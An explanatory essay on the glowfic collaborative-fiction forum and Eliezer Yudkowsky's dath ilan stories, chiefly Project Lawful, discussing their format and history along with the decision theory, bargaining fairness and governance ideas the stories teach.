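# Glowfic and Eliezer Yudkowsky's dath ilan stories

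## Glowfic: the forum, its format and its community

Glowfic is a form of collaborative fiction in which two or more authors write a story by taking turns posting as its characters, usually on the forum glowfic.com. It grew out of online role-playing in the early 2010s, and its stories range from half-hour exchanges to works that take a month to read. Many people outside the community know it through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the earliest researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, who posts there under the pen name Iarwain. His stories concern dath ilan, an invented alternative Earth whose people are good at coordination and train their children in rationality. He wrote the longest, Project Lawful (also called Planecrash), with an author known as lintamande. It has more than a million words.

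### What a thread looks like

A glowfic page resembles an internet discussion in which all the commenters are fictional characters. The opening post is at the top, and the replies follow in order. Together they make a thread, which may be a complete story or one instalment of a longer one. Beside each reply, the site shows the character's name and usually a small picture, which the author chooses to match the character's expression or mood. Sometimes an author posts only a picture, with no text, to show that the character responds with just a look.

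Authors call each reply a tag. According to *General information*, a glossary on the fan-run Glowfic Wiki, the word comes from authors telling each other "tag" when they have finished posting for that turn. The forum's "Tags Owed" page lists all the threads in which an author's coauthor posted last.

Newcomers tend to confuse the "next" and "Next Post" buttons because "post" can mean a whole thread or a single reply in it. A long thread spreads its replies over several pages, and "next" opens the next page of replies. "Next Post" skips any remaining replies and opens the next thread, which is roughly the next chapter.

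A late thread of Project Lawful, *if your writing projects never fail, you're not trying impossible enough projects*, shows how authors take turns. Its opening post is a single word, "Doombase", the name of the place, and 289 replies follow. In the first reply, Keltham, a man from dath ilan, sits cross-legged opposite Carissa, a wizard, in a small sealed space. They are about to read each other's minds by magic. He casts his spell from a scroll, notices that she lets it take hold, and signals that she can put on her headband, which raises her intelligence, and then cast the same spell on him. The reply ends there because Carissa's author decides what she does next.

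At the start of Carissa's side, she doubts that she will be able to think in front of Keltham and has decided not to force it. She puts on the crown-like headband and feels her mind expand. In the next reply she allows herself ten rounds (a round is a few seconds of game time) to enjoy the feeling. The full text of the reply after that is "Right, then, enough of that. Time to save the world." Over six more replies, she looks for an easy way out of her difficulties, fails to find one, and gets her distress under control. Then she casts her spell and looks up at Keltham, more curious than afraid.

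So one turn can run to ten replies, some several paragraphs long and some a single line. The next tag shows why people write this way. Carissa is now seeing inside Keltham's mind, and his author has to write the thoughts she finds there. Keltham has been watching her struggle with herself, so those thoughts are about how he dealt with the same troubles. His author's tag responds to the ten before it, and either author working alone would have had to invent both halves of the scene.

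Most threads have a fixed set of authors, typically two. The most common kind is the sandbox, which starts from a question like "what happens if we throw X at Y?", where X is often a character from one world and Y is another world. Many sandboxes soon trail off. A continuity is a collection of stories by the same coauthors, who usually intend the stories to connect or cross over at some point. Authors often bring strangers together in Milliways, a bar at the end of the universe that temporarily takes over doors in other worlds. Time in a character's home world typically pauses while they are inside, so an author can send them there for a conversation without disrupting their original plot.

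Authors also reuse characters across stories. A template is a group of characters who are in some sense the same person in different circumstances, and each version is an "alt". The alts of one template tend to share features, which the community calls attractors. For example, every character of the "Bell" template has the syllable "bel" in her name. When several alts from different universes meet, authors speak of a "peal", a term that began as a joke about bells.

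Anybody can post in an open thread. Some threads are open only on conditions, such as sending the host a private message first, and closed threads admit only their own authors. The site asks users to accept terms of service and a privacy policy, but authors set many of the rules that readers encounter. Authors also attach content warnings to individual threads, and readers see a notice when an author has general warnings that might apply. The warnings vary widely in tone. Those listed on Glowfic Wiki for a hospital story set in dath ilan include "ICU medicine in way too much detail" and "I am not kidding about the bodily fluids". Some readers complain that specific warnings at the top of a long story give away its plot, and would like the site to hide them behind a button.

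### From Dreamwidth to the Constellation

Glowfic grew out of role-playing on Dreamwidth, a blogging site where people wrote comments in character. Glowfic Wiki's *Real quick glowfic 101*, a beginner's guide, describes the result as "a cross between a text roleplay and a coauthored story" and credits two writers, Alicorn and Kappa, with starting it. Their first thread, "he couldn't have imagined", dates from September 2012, according to the timeline in Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic Events and Trends*. It began a continuity called *Effulgence*, which built on *Luminosity*, Alicorn's earlier *Twilight* fan fiction. The reading list in Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic guide compendium* remarks of *Effulgence* that "it will eat your life" and lists its reading time as a month.

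The name "glowfic" came almost two years later. A second continuity, *Incandescence*, had begun in March 2014, and because most of the titles referred to light, people were already talking about "glowy RP fiction". In July 2014 a member called Tulip started making a page for these stories on TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices. In response, another member, Lambda, coined "glowfic", and the others adopted it fairly quickly.

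The community later moved to its own site, which members call the Constellation. The code is public, and anyone with some patience can run a private copy. The instructions in *manya-t/glowfic*, one such copy of the code, explain how to fill a new database with sample users, continuities, characters, galleries, icons and templates. The software is structured around the hobby's own terms, which suggests that somebody wrote it for glowfic rather than adapting an ordinary forum. For conversation outside the stories, Lambda set up a chat channel in April 2016, and Tamien added a Discord server in March 2017, with a bot to pass messages between the two.

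The Amenta role-play on Tumblr may have brought in more members than anything else, according to Glowfic Wiki, which labels the suggestion as speculation. In 2017 Alicorn and lintamande wrote *in color*, a thread about the Amentans, a people with a caste system. In late spring lintamande started a Tumblr blog in the voice of an Amentan who wanted to abolish caste. Other people created Amentan blogs that summer and began to argue with each other in character. Once the game was busy enough, its participants added the events of *in color* as news for the bloggers to react to. The role-play lasted until summer 2018 and produced over 100 blogs, though not all were active at once. A successor, the Cascadia role-play, required the organisers' approval to join and ended the following winter.

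Large groups have since written on the Constellation itself. A project about the Scholomance, a school of magic, began in 2021 with lintamande as moderator. Unusually for glowfic, anyone can take part. Another project, the Chelish Constitutional Convention of 2024–25, is set in lintamande's version of Golarion, the fantasy world of the Pathfinder role-playing game. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Context Summary*, the country of Cheliax has spent seventy years under a government that worked to send as many of its citizens as possible to Hell. A band of heroes has liberated it and called a convention to write a constitution, but most of the population doesn't know what a constitutional convention is. The heroes come from a tabletop campaign that lintamande had run for five players.

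The forum's current size is hard to estimate. An undated search of the fan wiki listed 922 entries, including authors, settings and continuities. That is a poor measure of the forum, since the wiki keeps a list of authors who have opted in to coverage, and Glowfic Wiki's *Info for wiki-ers* records conditions that some of them set, such as the coauthor's consent. The numbers in the forum's thread addresses are a better guide. They had passed 6,000 by the time of the dath ilan stories, which suggests thousands of threads, though many were presumably abandoned.

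Glowfic was well under way before Yudkowsky joined. The reading list in the *compendium*, written in 2019–20, recommends about fifty works, none of them by Iarwain, Yudkowsky's pen name. Seven are set in Golarion, so the setting of Project Lawful already had its own readers and conventions before he brought dath ilan into it.

### Medianworlds

Yudkowsky did change the fashion in settings. A medianworld, or "medianverse", is an invented world in which the author would be the average person. Lorec and gustaf's *Medianworld* describes it as an extrapolation from one person's personality to "what the world would be like if the median person were me". Personalities vary as much as they do on Earth, but around a different average. If the author is unusually blunt by Earth's standards, people in the medianworld are blunt on average, about half are blunter than the author, and someone of ordinary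 tact on Earth would seem eccentric there. The author then has to work out what society such people would build, including its customs, its government and the order in which it invents things.

An author can ask what sort of world would produce people like this, or take the people as given and ask what sort of world they would make. Only the first question requires the author to explain how the population came to be that way. An author who answers the second may have thought hard about institutions without giving any reason to believe that a real society could develop into the one described.

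A closely related form is the "author alien", for which the writer also redesigns the body to suit the psychology. The earliest example that the community has found on the forum is an author alien, the krissan, which ChaosMagic and Decima created in 2020. The medianworld version became popular in 2021, after Iarwain began posting stories about people from dath ilan. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* traces dath ilan to an April Fool's Day post on Tumblr about a place that had solved all its coordination problems and taught decision theory in school. It became Yudkowsky's medianworld only later, and some details in the early stories no longer hold.

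Other authors created quite different worlds, including Alicorn's Green and NormalAnomaly's Anomaland. Westwind's Ozytopia, like dath ilan, first appeared as an April Fool's post. In Swimmer963's Bicameral, most people have multiple personalities, each classed as Law or Chaos. The world has a part above ground for Law and a part below ground for Chaos.

Once several of these worlds existed, their authors started writing stories in which the worlds meet. In "once you have reached the summit of your own heart", delegates from six worlds, including dath ilan and Green, hold a diplomatic meeting. At least five more summit threads followed with other participants. Iarwain has since declared the first one non-canonical for dath ilan, so it is not a reliable guide to what Yudkowsky thinks about his world.

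By May 2022 the fashion had moved on to review threads, in which the inhabitants of one world invite fiction from all the others, then comment on it, sort it into categories and in some cases censor it. Westwind's opening entry, whose title included the phrase "a horrible medianworld", had a censorship bureau as its host. Audere's was called "PLEASE SEND MAGIC or fiction if you don't have any magic". Iarwain contributed a closed thread with Cheliax as the host. Though the premise is a joke, a society's reaction to a foreign novel reveals assumptions that the society's author might never have thought to list. The prompt has also spread to LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky founded, where the discussion around *mechanism design of yet another median world* extends to a general database of jokes, tagged by category and context.

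### Reading glowfic as a book

Many people who like the ideas in these stories dislike the form, mainly because of its structure. An author who posts a tag does not know what the coauthor will do with it, and cannot rewrite posts that others have already answered. A slow scene that a novelist would cut to a paragraph in the second draft therefore stays several pages long, while an important turn in the plot may pass in a line or two because nobody knew at the time that it would matter. Mistakes stay in as well. One Project Lawful author misunderstood how the Pathfinder spell Message works, then kept to the misunderstanding for consistency. A thread may also have no chapters, so readers must choose their own stopping points.

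Admirers reply that watching the authors respond to each other is part of the pleasure. The mind-reading scene supports this, since much of its interest lies in seeing what one author makes of the ten replies the other has just posted. But this defends glowfic as a performance and does little for a reader who wanted a novel. The authors also rarely improvise from nothing. Both Golarion and dath ilan had years of invention behind them when Project Lawful began. That preparation helps keep the world consistent, but it doesn't solve the pacing problem, which comes from not knowing the plot.

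Fans have written software to make glowfic easier to read. One wrote a program that downloads a thread and turns it into an e-book, and another used that code to build a web reader with a dark mode and adjustable text width. Another e-book version moves the names and pictures to the right so that they interrupt the prose less. In plain text without names or pictures, it is often unclear who is speaking, and replies that consist only of a picture disappear. Glowfic Wiki also has a fan-made table of contents for Project Lawful, which divides the story into chapters and gives word counts, beginning with a 365-word prologue. Fans made it for a read-along podcast called *It Makes Sense If You Understand Decision Theory*.

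## The dath ilan stories and Project Lawful

Spoilers for all of Project Lawful, including its ending, follow from here on.

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan, a parallel Earth, on April Fool's Day 2014 in a post called "My April Fools Day Confession". He claimed to be an average person from that world and said none of his ideas were original. According to LessWrong's *Dath Ilan*, a wiki entry he helped edit, he had supposedly taken them from the standard education there. On April Fool's Day 2021, he returned to the joke on Facebook and took questions as a visitor from dath ilan.

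By then dath ilan was a detailed setting. A billion people live under a single world government, called Governance. Their average IQ is 143 by Earth's standards, after generations of subsidies meant to raise it. Cars drive themselves through tunnels, and the streets stay dark enough to see the stars. People hold shares instead of keeping money in a bank, and a fraction of the shares sells automatically whenever they buy something. Everyone who dies goes into cryonic storage, and a murderer who doesn't want the victim to be lost for good can call the Surreptitious Head Removers, a public service sworn not to report the crime.

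In the glowfic version, unlike the 2014 post, dath ilan has hidden its whole history from its own people at great expense, putting away the old books and mothballing the old cities. The public doesn't know why, just as it doesn't know about the secret AI project in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*. The missing history is very convenient for an author, because a dath ilani who lands in a badly run country has never read about one and has to work out from scratch what is wrong with it.

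Most of the shorter threads depend on this. Thellim, a matchmaker, appears in two that Yudkowsky wrote with Alicorn. She arrives in the fantasy world of Velgarth in "a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court" and in another glowfic setting, Eclipse, in "but hurting people is wrong". Both are among the early stories that Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* treats as partly out of date.

Merrin, a medic, is Swimmer963's character. In "a dath ilani EMT in queen abrogail's court", written with Yudkowsky, she ends up in Cheliax. The content warnings begin with "cheliax" and "just cheliax" and end with "have we mentioned that this story takes place in cheliax". Swimmer963 wrote "to face the death you're never that far from" alone and set it in dath ilan, where Merrin treats a man whose boat has capsized. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* has a timeline of the case, from his rescue eleven minutes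 after he goes under to his first apple juice on the tenth day. The thread's warnings call its dath ilan "dubiously canonical", but it shows how dath ilan handles an ordinary emergency, which the stories about stranded travellers can't do.

### Keltham in Cheliax

Project Lawful was still in its first volume in April 2022. It had passed a million words when Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong that year, and a reader who read it in 2025 put its length at 1.8 million. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* has notes on three long volumes: *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, *project lawful and their oblivious boyfriend*, and *my fun research project has more existential risk than I anticipated*. Further threads continue the plot. Yudkowsky writes Keltham, and lintamande writes Carissa Sevar and several other characters. Other authors make smaller contributions. The story contains explicit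 sex, abuse and torture.

Keltham is a young man, a little cleverer and rather more selfish than the average dath ilani, who hopes to become a "mad investor". He dies in a plane crash and wakes in Golarion near Carissa, a military wizard from Cheliax, who reports him to her government. Cheliax belongs to Asmodeus, the god who rules Hell, and Keltham does not know that Cheliax tries to send its people there. In an early exchange that TV Tropes reproduces, Carissa suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan, so that he can collect the souls of its dead instead of letting them cease to exist. Keltham, whose world freezes its dead in the hope of saving them, agrees enthusiastically.

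Keltham decides to give Cheliax a scientific and industrial revolution, and the government supplies a class of students. Carissa and the students have to learn as much as possible before he discovers what Hell is, and change him enough that he might stay once he does. They present a milder version of the country, which the characters call alterCheliax, and need to keep its details consistent. Keltham keeps track of oddities and estimates the probability that he is the target of a conspiracy.

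The lessons are therefore also scenes of espionage. In a class from the first volume, subtitled *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, Keltham describes lining up four students in random order and giving eight sweets to whoever stands second, then asks how many each student should expect on average. "Two," they answer at once. Keltham wanted them to work through all 24 possible orders, but dath ilan has a rule against telling children they found the right answer in the wrong way, so he has to invent a problem on which the shortcut fails. Two students get the new problem wrong, and a third, Asmodia, corrects them. Carissa, who is supervising the deception, starts to wonder whether Asmodia is showing off to get Keltham's attention or to make herself hard to replace. Carissa also considers falling behind on purpose so that Keltham won't take her for a ringleader, but decides he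 would like her less if she did.

Keltham eventually learns the truth and leaves for another country, Osirion. Four months after his arrival, he is prepared to destroy all of creation if necessary to end Hell, and Carissa is looking for another way.

A shorter thread, *Carissa lands on a crashing plane in dath ilan*, reverses the premise by making Carissa the stranger. She uses a Feather Fall spell to slow the plane before its cockpit hits a slope of loose rock.

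### The four parts of Law

Keltham teaches Law, the story's word for the mathematics of sound reasoning and choice. *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, a reader's index, lists seventeen lectures, beginning with validity and including one on chemistry. The logic lessons start nearly 60,000 words into the story, going by the word counts in the fan-made table of contents.

Keltham begins with logic, though Cheliax would rather have steel, because Golarion has magic and its physics may differ from dath ilan's in ways he hasn't noticed. He tells the class he is more sure that the principles of Law still hold in Golarion than he is of why snowflakes there have six sides.

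Validity concerns which conclusions follow from which premises. If nothing is both red and blue, and this thing is red, then it isn't blue, and the same inference works for any two properties. Keltham presents first-order logic, the standard formal system for statements about "all" and "some", as a structure that mathematics singles out. Kurt Gödel proved that it is complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises in every possible interpretation has a proof. Per Lindström later proved that any more expressive logic lacks at least one of two other useful properties. But first-order logic can't describe the natural numbers without also admitting unintended structures, which is one reason to want a stronger logic.

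Probability covers degrees of belief, which should be numbers that obey the rules of probability. A reasoner should revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Utility covers choice. If an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, every outcome can be given a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. Coordination covers how several agents can act together so that each gets more of what it wants than it would by acting separately. Keltham calls the mathematics of coordination less beautiful than the rest, and no single theorem settles how agents should coordinate.

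He usually argues by listing a few conditions that seem too obvious to reject, then showing that only one mathematical answer meets all of them. For utility, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard list in the 1940s. They assume that an agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never run in a circle. They also assume that mixing both gambles with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which one it prefers, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, and the utility numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

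Probability and utility also come with the claim that someone can exploit an agent who departs from the answer. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. A person who gives rain a probability of 0.6 should consider 60 cents a fair price. If the same person gives no rain a probability of 0.6, then 60 cents is also a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the day stays dry. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so the buyer gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the person for 80 cents and collect $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit in this way unless the two probabilities add up to 1.

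A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the Dutch Book theorem identifies when one party to several bets is certain to lose money overall. A similar argument, with some bets made before the evidence arrives and some after, supports updating by Bayes' theorem. The counterpart for utility is the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps has the original drink and three cents less.

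Keltham teaches fairness in the same style, but it does not work the same way. In the class with the sweets, he names four conditions for dividing the gains from joint work. Exactly one formula satisfies them, but the mathematics does not settle whether to accept the conditions. In a comment on the review *Planecrash*, a reader points out that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person with a different idea of fairness. Splitting everything evenly breaks the last condition, and one of Keltham's own students asks whether the class ever agreed on a definition that rules out an even split.

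### What the theorems prove about real agents

A Dutch book guarantees a loss only if the agent accepts all of its bets. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives the example of a person drinking a glass of eggnog, whose probabilities for finishing it and for passing out first add up to 1.05, so that the drinker loses five cents either way. The argument requires what the essay calls the "Will-to-wager Assumption", that the drinker will accept any bet at the price those probabilities imply. A real person can take the first bet and decline the second. The probabilities would still be inconsistent, which is a real fault, but the loss would no longer be guaranteed.

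The theorems also require more than anybody could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives three versions of one condition, in which the agent must be certain of the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), of every logical truth, or of every necessary truth. Nobody recognises all the logical truths, and anyone who did would have no unsolved problems in mathematics.

Another difficulty is what the numbers describe. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a philosopher's draft, distinguishes two readings. For a realist, the probabilities are degrees of belief that exist in the agent's mind and help cause its preferences. A constructivist thinks that the preferences come first and that the probabilities are a convenient way of writing them down. The theorems do not show which view is right. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that numbers that break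 the rules of probability can represent the same preferences, if the rule for choosing changes to match. It is also easy to find a utility function that fits an agent's choices if one describes the outcomes finely enough. For example, the drinker who keeps paying to swap tea, coffee and juice may enjoy swapping.

Yudkowsky's case rests partly on the number of coherence theorems. In his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes a very large family of them and says he doesn't know even 5% of the variants. The theorems start from different assumptions and arrive at the same structure, and he thinks no rival has comparable support. He offers expected utility as the best answer for now.

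He also replies to the point that real agents are never perfectly coherent. A powerful machine intelligence might go in circles somewhere because avoiding it would take too much computation. But humans would be no better than the machine at finding the circle, so it makes sense for humans to treat the machine as coherent.

This is a fair reason not to bet on outwitting something much smarter than yourself. But it is much weaker than the claim that the machine contains a utility function. It also doesn't apply to agents whose mistakes other people can see, which includes everyone on Earth.

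The thread with the mind-reading scene, *the meeting of their minds*, contains an argument that a coherent agent almost never changes its own utility function. If Keltham made himself mind less about destroying creation, he would still do the same thing in the future he considers most likely. But in some unlikely futures where he ought to change his mind, he would go ahead anyway, which the present Keltham considers a loss. A coherent agent would gain nothing to make up for that loss, while a human would suffer less when making the choice. Keltham knows that he isn't coherent and that the temptation is therefore real, but he leaves his pain in place. In this scene, Law is a standard that lintamande's and Yudkowsky's characters fall short of in ways that matter to the plot.

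### How dath ilan governs itself

In his lecture on Governance, Keltham tries to derive a state the way he derives everything else. He asks the class to imagine educated people with no institutions, standing on a grassy plain. They understand cooperation and game theory, but nobody will sow a field if others can eat the crop. So they agree to behave as if the crop had an invisible tag with the sower's name on it. Trade, contracts and corporations follow once people can change the names on the tags.

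As a small boy, Keltham thought that this was the whole of justice. A teacher asked him to imagine that one woman, Elzbeth, had come to own all the land in the world, perhaps through entirely voluntary trades, and asked why children born afterwards should respect her tags when the system gave them nothing. Keltham stomped around, then gave in. In dath ilan, landholders pay rent on the unimproved value of their land, competitive bidding sets the price, and everyone is born with a share in the proceeds. Keltham at once demanded his share in cash, but learned that it already pays for, among other things, oversight of the police, emergency cryonics teams, elections and the Quiet Cities, which house the 5% of people who can't be happy in the rest of Civilization.

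Voting in dath ilan is indirect. Keltham says that cities have tried direct democracy and ordinary elections. Both can work with fifty people, he says, but fail with ten thousand, because voters can't give enough attention to the issues or to the strangers asking for their support. So each voter hands their vote to somebody they can talk to, and that person passes it to someone higher up.

| Level | Votes behind each person | Notes |
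|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 50 to 200 | Extra votes count for less above 200 |
| Elector | 4,000 to 25,000 | Chosen by 50 to 200 Delegates |
| Representative | 300,000 to 3,000,000 | About a thousand in the world |
| Legislator | The nine with the most votes | Extra votes count for less above twice the median |

At each level, people list three choices for the level above. They can strike a name off immediately but must wait 60 days to add one or change the order. This lets voters quickly drop someone who has angered them but prevents a charismatic newcomer from taking over the government in a day. A Delegate can never become an Elector, and the same rule applies at each level, so those above can't reward obedience with promotion.

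A Legislator must read each regulation aloud and so accept responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another has to read it aloud, or it lapses. In the executive branch, too, one person should be responsible for each decision. Keltham argues that committees and elaborate rules make power harder to see, which helps people escape blame.

The Keepers act as a check on all this. They have the most rigorous training in rationality, and others trust them to do exactly what they have promised. The head of the military answers to both the Chief Executive and a Keeper, who can block any attempt to dismiss, demote or underpay that officer. The officer could therefore refuse if the government ordered the army to crush resistance.

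Every year the whole population also rehearses a revolution at the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival. In some years they have to defeat a Hypothetical Corrupted Governance Military, and in others they must distrust every existing politician and build a working government by the end of the day. The practice lowers the economic cost of a real revolt, which limits how badly a government can behave before people remove it. It also lets them estimate that cost, at about 5% of a year's output.

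### Judging a fictional constitution

A thousand Representatives with a million votes each would account for a billion people, which matches dath ilan's population. At 50 to 200 votes per Delegate, between one voter in 50 and one in 200 has to take on the job and be interested enough in politics to do it well, a difficulty the lecture doesn't address. Keltham doesn't claim to have derived a unique answer. He says that by dath ilani standards, Governance is "a giant ugly hack" wherever first principles leave a choice.

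Fiction can't show how a political system would work in practice. Keltham sounds as if he is reporting an experiment when he says that republics fail at ten thousand voters, but Yudkowsky made up the result. The explanation about limited attention may still be right, and readers can check it against elections on Earth.

The invented population is a further problem, as it is in any medianworld. Some readers of the 2021 question session complained that the explanation for how dath ilan had solved a problem was often that its people were good at coordination. One argued that cleverness could make matters worse, because a smarter drug regulator would reject more applications over small errors and smarter companies would hide their errors better. Another thought that a public which understood economics and game theory would be harder to fool, so fewer of these contests would persist. The stories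 can't settle this disagreement because their author assumed one side of it. Dath ilan's history is also hidden, so even the characters don't know how their society came to be this way.

The Keepers are the hardest part to transfer. The military override works only if the Keeper is certain to honour the promise, and Keltham concedes that a paranoid citizen might suspect the Keepers of secretly running the army through "talk-control", the power to steer people by conversation. He answers that if such a power exists, no rearrangement of offices would help. Other parts demand much less of the people involved. A town council could adopt the rule about reading regulations aloud and learn within a few years which regulations nobody would defend.

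## Fairness, threats and decision theory in Project Lawful

Keltham's ideas about coordination depend on a theory of choice that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why they wanted a new theory. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert without a wallet. A driver who is good at spotting lies offers a lift into town for $10, to be paid on arrival.

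Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action that causes the best outcome. Once in town, the traveller has already had the lift and paying would only lose them $10, so they don't pay. The traveller can foresee this in the desert and so can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver notices this and leaves.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. The driver in the desert was predicting what the traveller would do in town. If the procedure's output is "pay", the traveller loses $10 and lives.

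The driver doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1 million and the driver judges correctly 60% of the time. A traveller who would pay has a 60% chance of a lift, worth about $600,000, while one who would keep the money has a 40% chance, worth $400,000.

A person with ordinary gratitude would pay anyway, but a theory of choice should also work for agents who have none. The more serious problem is that functional decision theory is incomplete. The agent has to work out what would happen if its procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and nobody has fully explained how.

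### What each person should get

The theory also applies to bargaining, because an agent that others expect to accept bad deals will be offered bad deals. To recognise a bad deal, though, the agent needs some idea of a fair one. Keltham uses the Shapley value, the only formula that meets the four conditions he gives his class:

- The shares add up to everything the group produces.
- People who make identical contributions get identical shares.
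- A person's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.
- A person who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

A person's share is the average amount they add to the total when people join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose A alone earns 2, B alone earns 4, and together they earn 12. If A comes first, A adds 2 and B adds 10. If B comes first, B adds 4 and A adds 8. A's share is therefore 5 and B's is 7. Each gets what they could have earned alone, plus half of the extra 6 they produce together.

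### Twelve jellychips

People who want to be fair can still disagree about what is fair. Dath ilan prepares its children for this with the ultimatum game. One child proposes how to divide 12 jellychips, a kind of sweet. If the other child rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

Under causal decision theory, the second child should accept a single jellychip, since one is better than none, and a proposer who knows this will offer only one. If the second child refuses everything below 6, the proposer has no reason to offer less. But then two children whose ideas of fairness differ even slightly may both get nothing.

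The next day, older children explain the solution. A child who is offered 5 when 6 would be fair should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer, who is trying to keep 7, then gets slightly less than 6 on average. If the proposer tries to keep 8, the probability should be a little further below 6/8, so that the greedier proposal earns even less on average. The adults insist that this isn't retaliation. The proposer may have made an honest mistake, and the responder only needs to make sure that the proposer doesn't gain from it.

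In general, let F be the share that the responder considers fair for the proposer, and K the larger amount that the proposer wants to keep. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below F/K, so the proposer's expected gain is slightly below F. At exactly F/K, the proposer would gain F on average from any unfair split and would have no reason to prefer the fair one.

Yudkowsky (2016) suggests in *Ultimatum Game* raising F/K to the power 1.01. If the players are dividing $10 and $5 is fair, the responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer then expects $4.99 and the responder $3.33. If the offer is $1, the responder accepts about 55% of the time and the proposer expects $4.97.

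A reader of the story thought of the simpler rule of accepting an offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. The proposer again does best by offering half, so nobody can exploit this rule either, but it wastes far more money. The table compares the acceptance rates for a $10 split with people's behaviour in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Refuse anything unfair | Accept in proportion | Jellychip rule | People in the experiment |
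|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 96% |
| $4 | 0% | 40% | Just below 83.3% | 79% |
| $3 | 0% | 30% | Just below 71.4% | 45% |
| $2 | 0% | 20% | Just below 62.5% | 27% |
| $1 | 0% | 10% | Just below 55.6% | 20% |

People punish very unfair offers much more heavily than the jellychip rule does. A proposer who offered them $3 would expect to earn only $3.15. They are more forgiving of small differences. Participants with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, were too forgiving. These participants accepted 92% of $4 offers, so a proposer could expect to earn $5.52 by offering them $4 but only $4.95 by making a fair offer.

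The children then play a harder version, in which two of them solve a puzzle together and one may work much harder than the other. Somebody suggests that each child rate their own effort and that the two divide the jellychips in that ratio. If one child's effort is equivalent to 3 jellychips and the other's to 1, this gives a split of 9 and 3. The Shapley value gives 7 and 5, which leaves each child 4 ahead after subtracting their effort. The children don't find a precise measure of effort, but they reject fewer offers as their ideas of fairness converge. A child who thinks an offer was too generous may accept it and toss a jellychip back.

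Yudkowsky described the idea before the story, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two players get 8 points each if they can't agree. The first player thinks a fair deal would give them 12 each, while the second thinks it would give the first player 11 and the second 13. If the first player accepted that, people would have a reason to exaggerate what they think they deserve. But the first player can safely accept a deal that gives the first player 10 and the second 11, because the second player still gets less than 12. The 2013 version relies on deals that are worse for both sides, and the random rejections came later. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) restates the idea mathematically, giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

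Some waste seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that any bargaining method that always avoids waste gives somebody a reason to lie about what they want.

### A game of chicken

In September 2024 a LessWrong member extended the jellychip rule to threats, and posted the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. One example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, both lose 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. The example treats it as fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.

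If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects 5p − 100(1 − p). This is less than the 2 expected from the coin toss as long as p is below about 97.1%. At 97%, for example, the committed driver expects only 1.85. The other driver expects to lose 3.97, which is far better than losing 100 by never swerving but worse than losing 1 by always swerving. The driver accepts the extra loss to discourage such commitments.

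This only works if enough people follow the rule. On a 2016 page, Yudkowsky considers "doves", who accept bad offers more readily than everyone else, and finds that a small number of them can make unfair offers profitable. The same is true in chicken: if more than one driver in 21 always swerved and the others swerved 97% of the time, committing to go straight would do better than the coin toss. The others could compensate by swerving less often, but they would crash more often.

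### Objections to the rule

The jellychip lesson assumes a single offer, but real bargaining often continues after a refusal. A proposer might ask for $9 out of $10, planning to offer an even split if refused. The responder accepts the first offer about half the time, so the proposer expects about $7, the average of $9 and $5. The 2024 extension's author replied that the responder should refuse every opening offer that the proposer might improve, explain this rule, and use random rejection only for the final offer.

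That closes the loophole but may also prevent good trades. A seller might come back with a better price because another sale fell through, and the buyer often can't tell this from a bargaining tactic. Yudkowsky makes a related point about competition in his 2013 post. A buyer who gets only half the paperclips they wanted, at an unfairly low price, loses nothing if the shop next door will sell them the other half on the same terms. The responder therefore has to consider what the other side can expect from all its opportunities, which is usually hard to know.

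Another objection is that the argument for refusing threats works equally well for making them. A target benefits from refusing no matter what the threatener has committed to, because then threats don't pay, but a threatener can likewise stop refusal from paying by threatening no matter what the target has committed to. Yudkowsky acknowledges that neither side has an obvious way to commit "logically first".

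The reply is that the order doesn't matter, because a responder can treat a $4 offer the same way whether or not the proposer has sworn to make it. This shows that the target's policy is consistent, but not that the threatener is making a mistake. A critic suggested that potential targets might gain an advantage by cooperating, though other differences could favour the threateners. Yudkowsky's only answer to this objection has been that he expects very intelligent agents to find a way to avoid mutual destruction.

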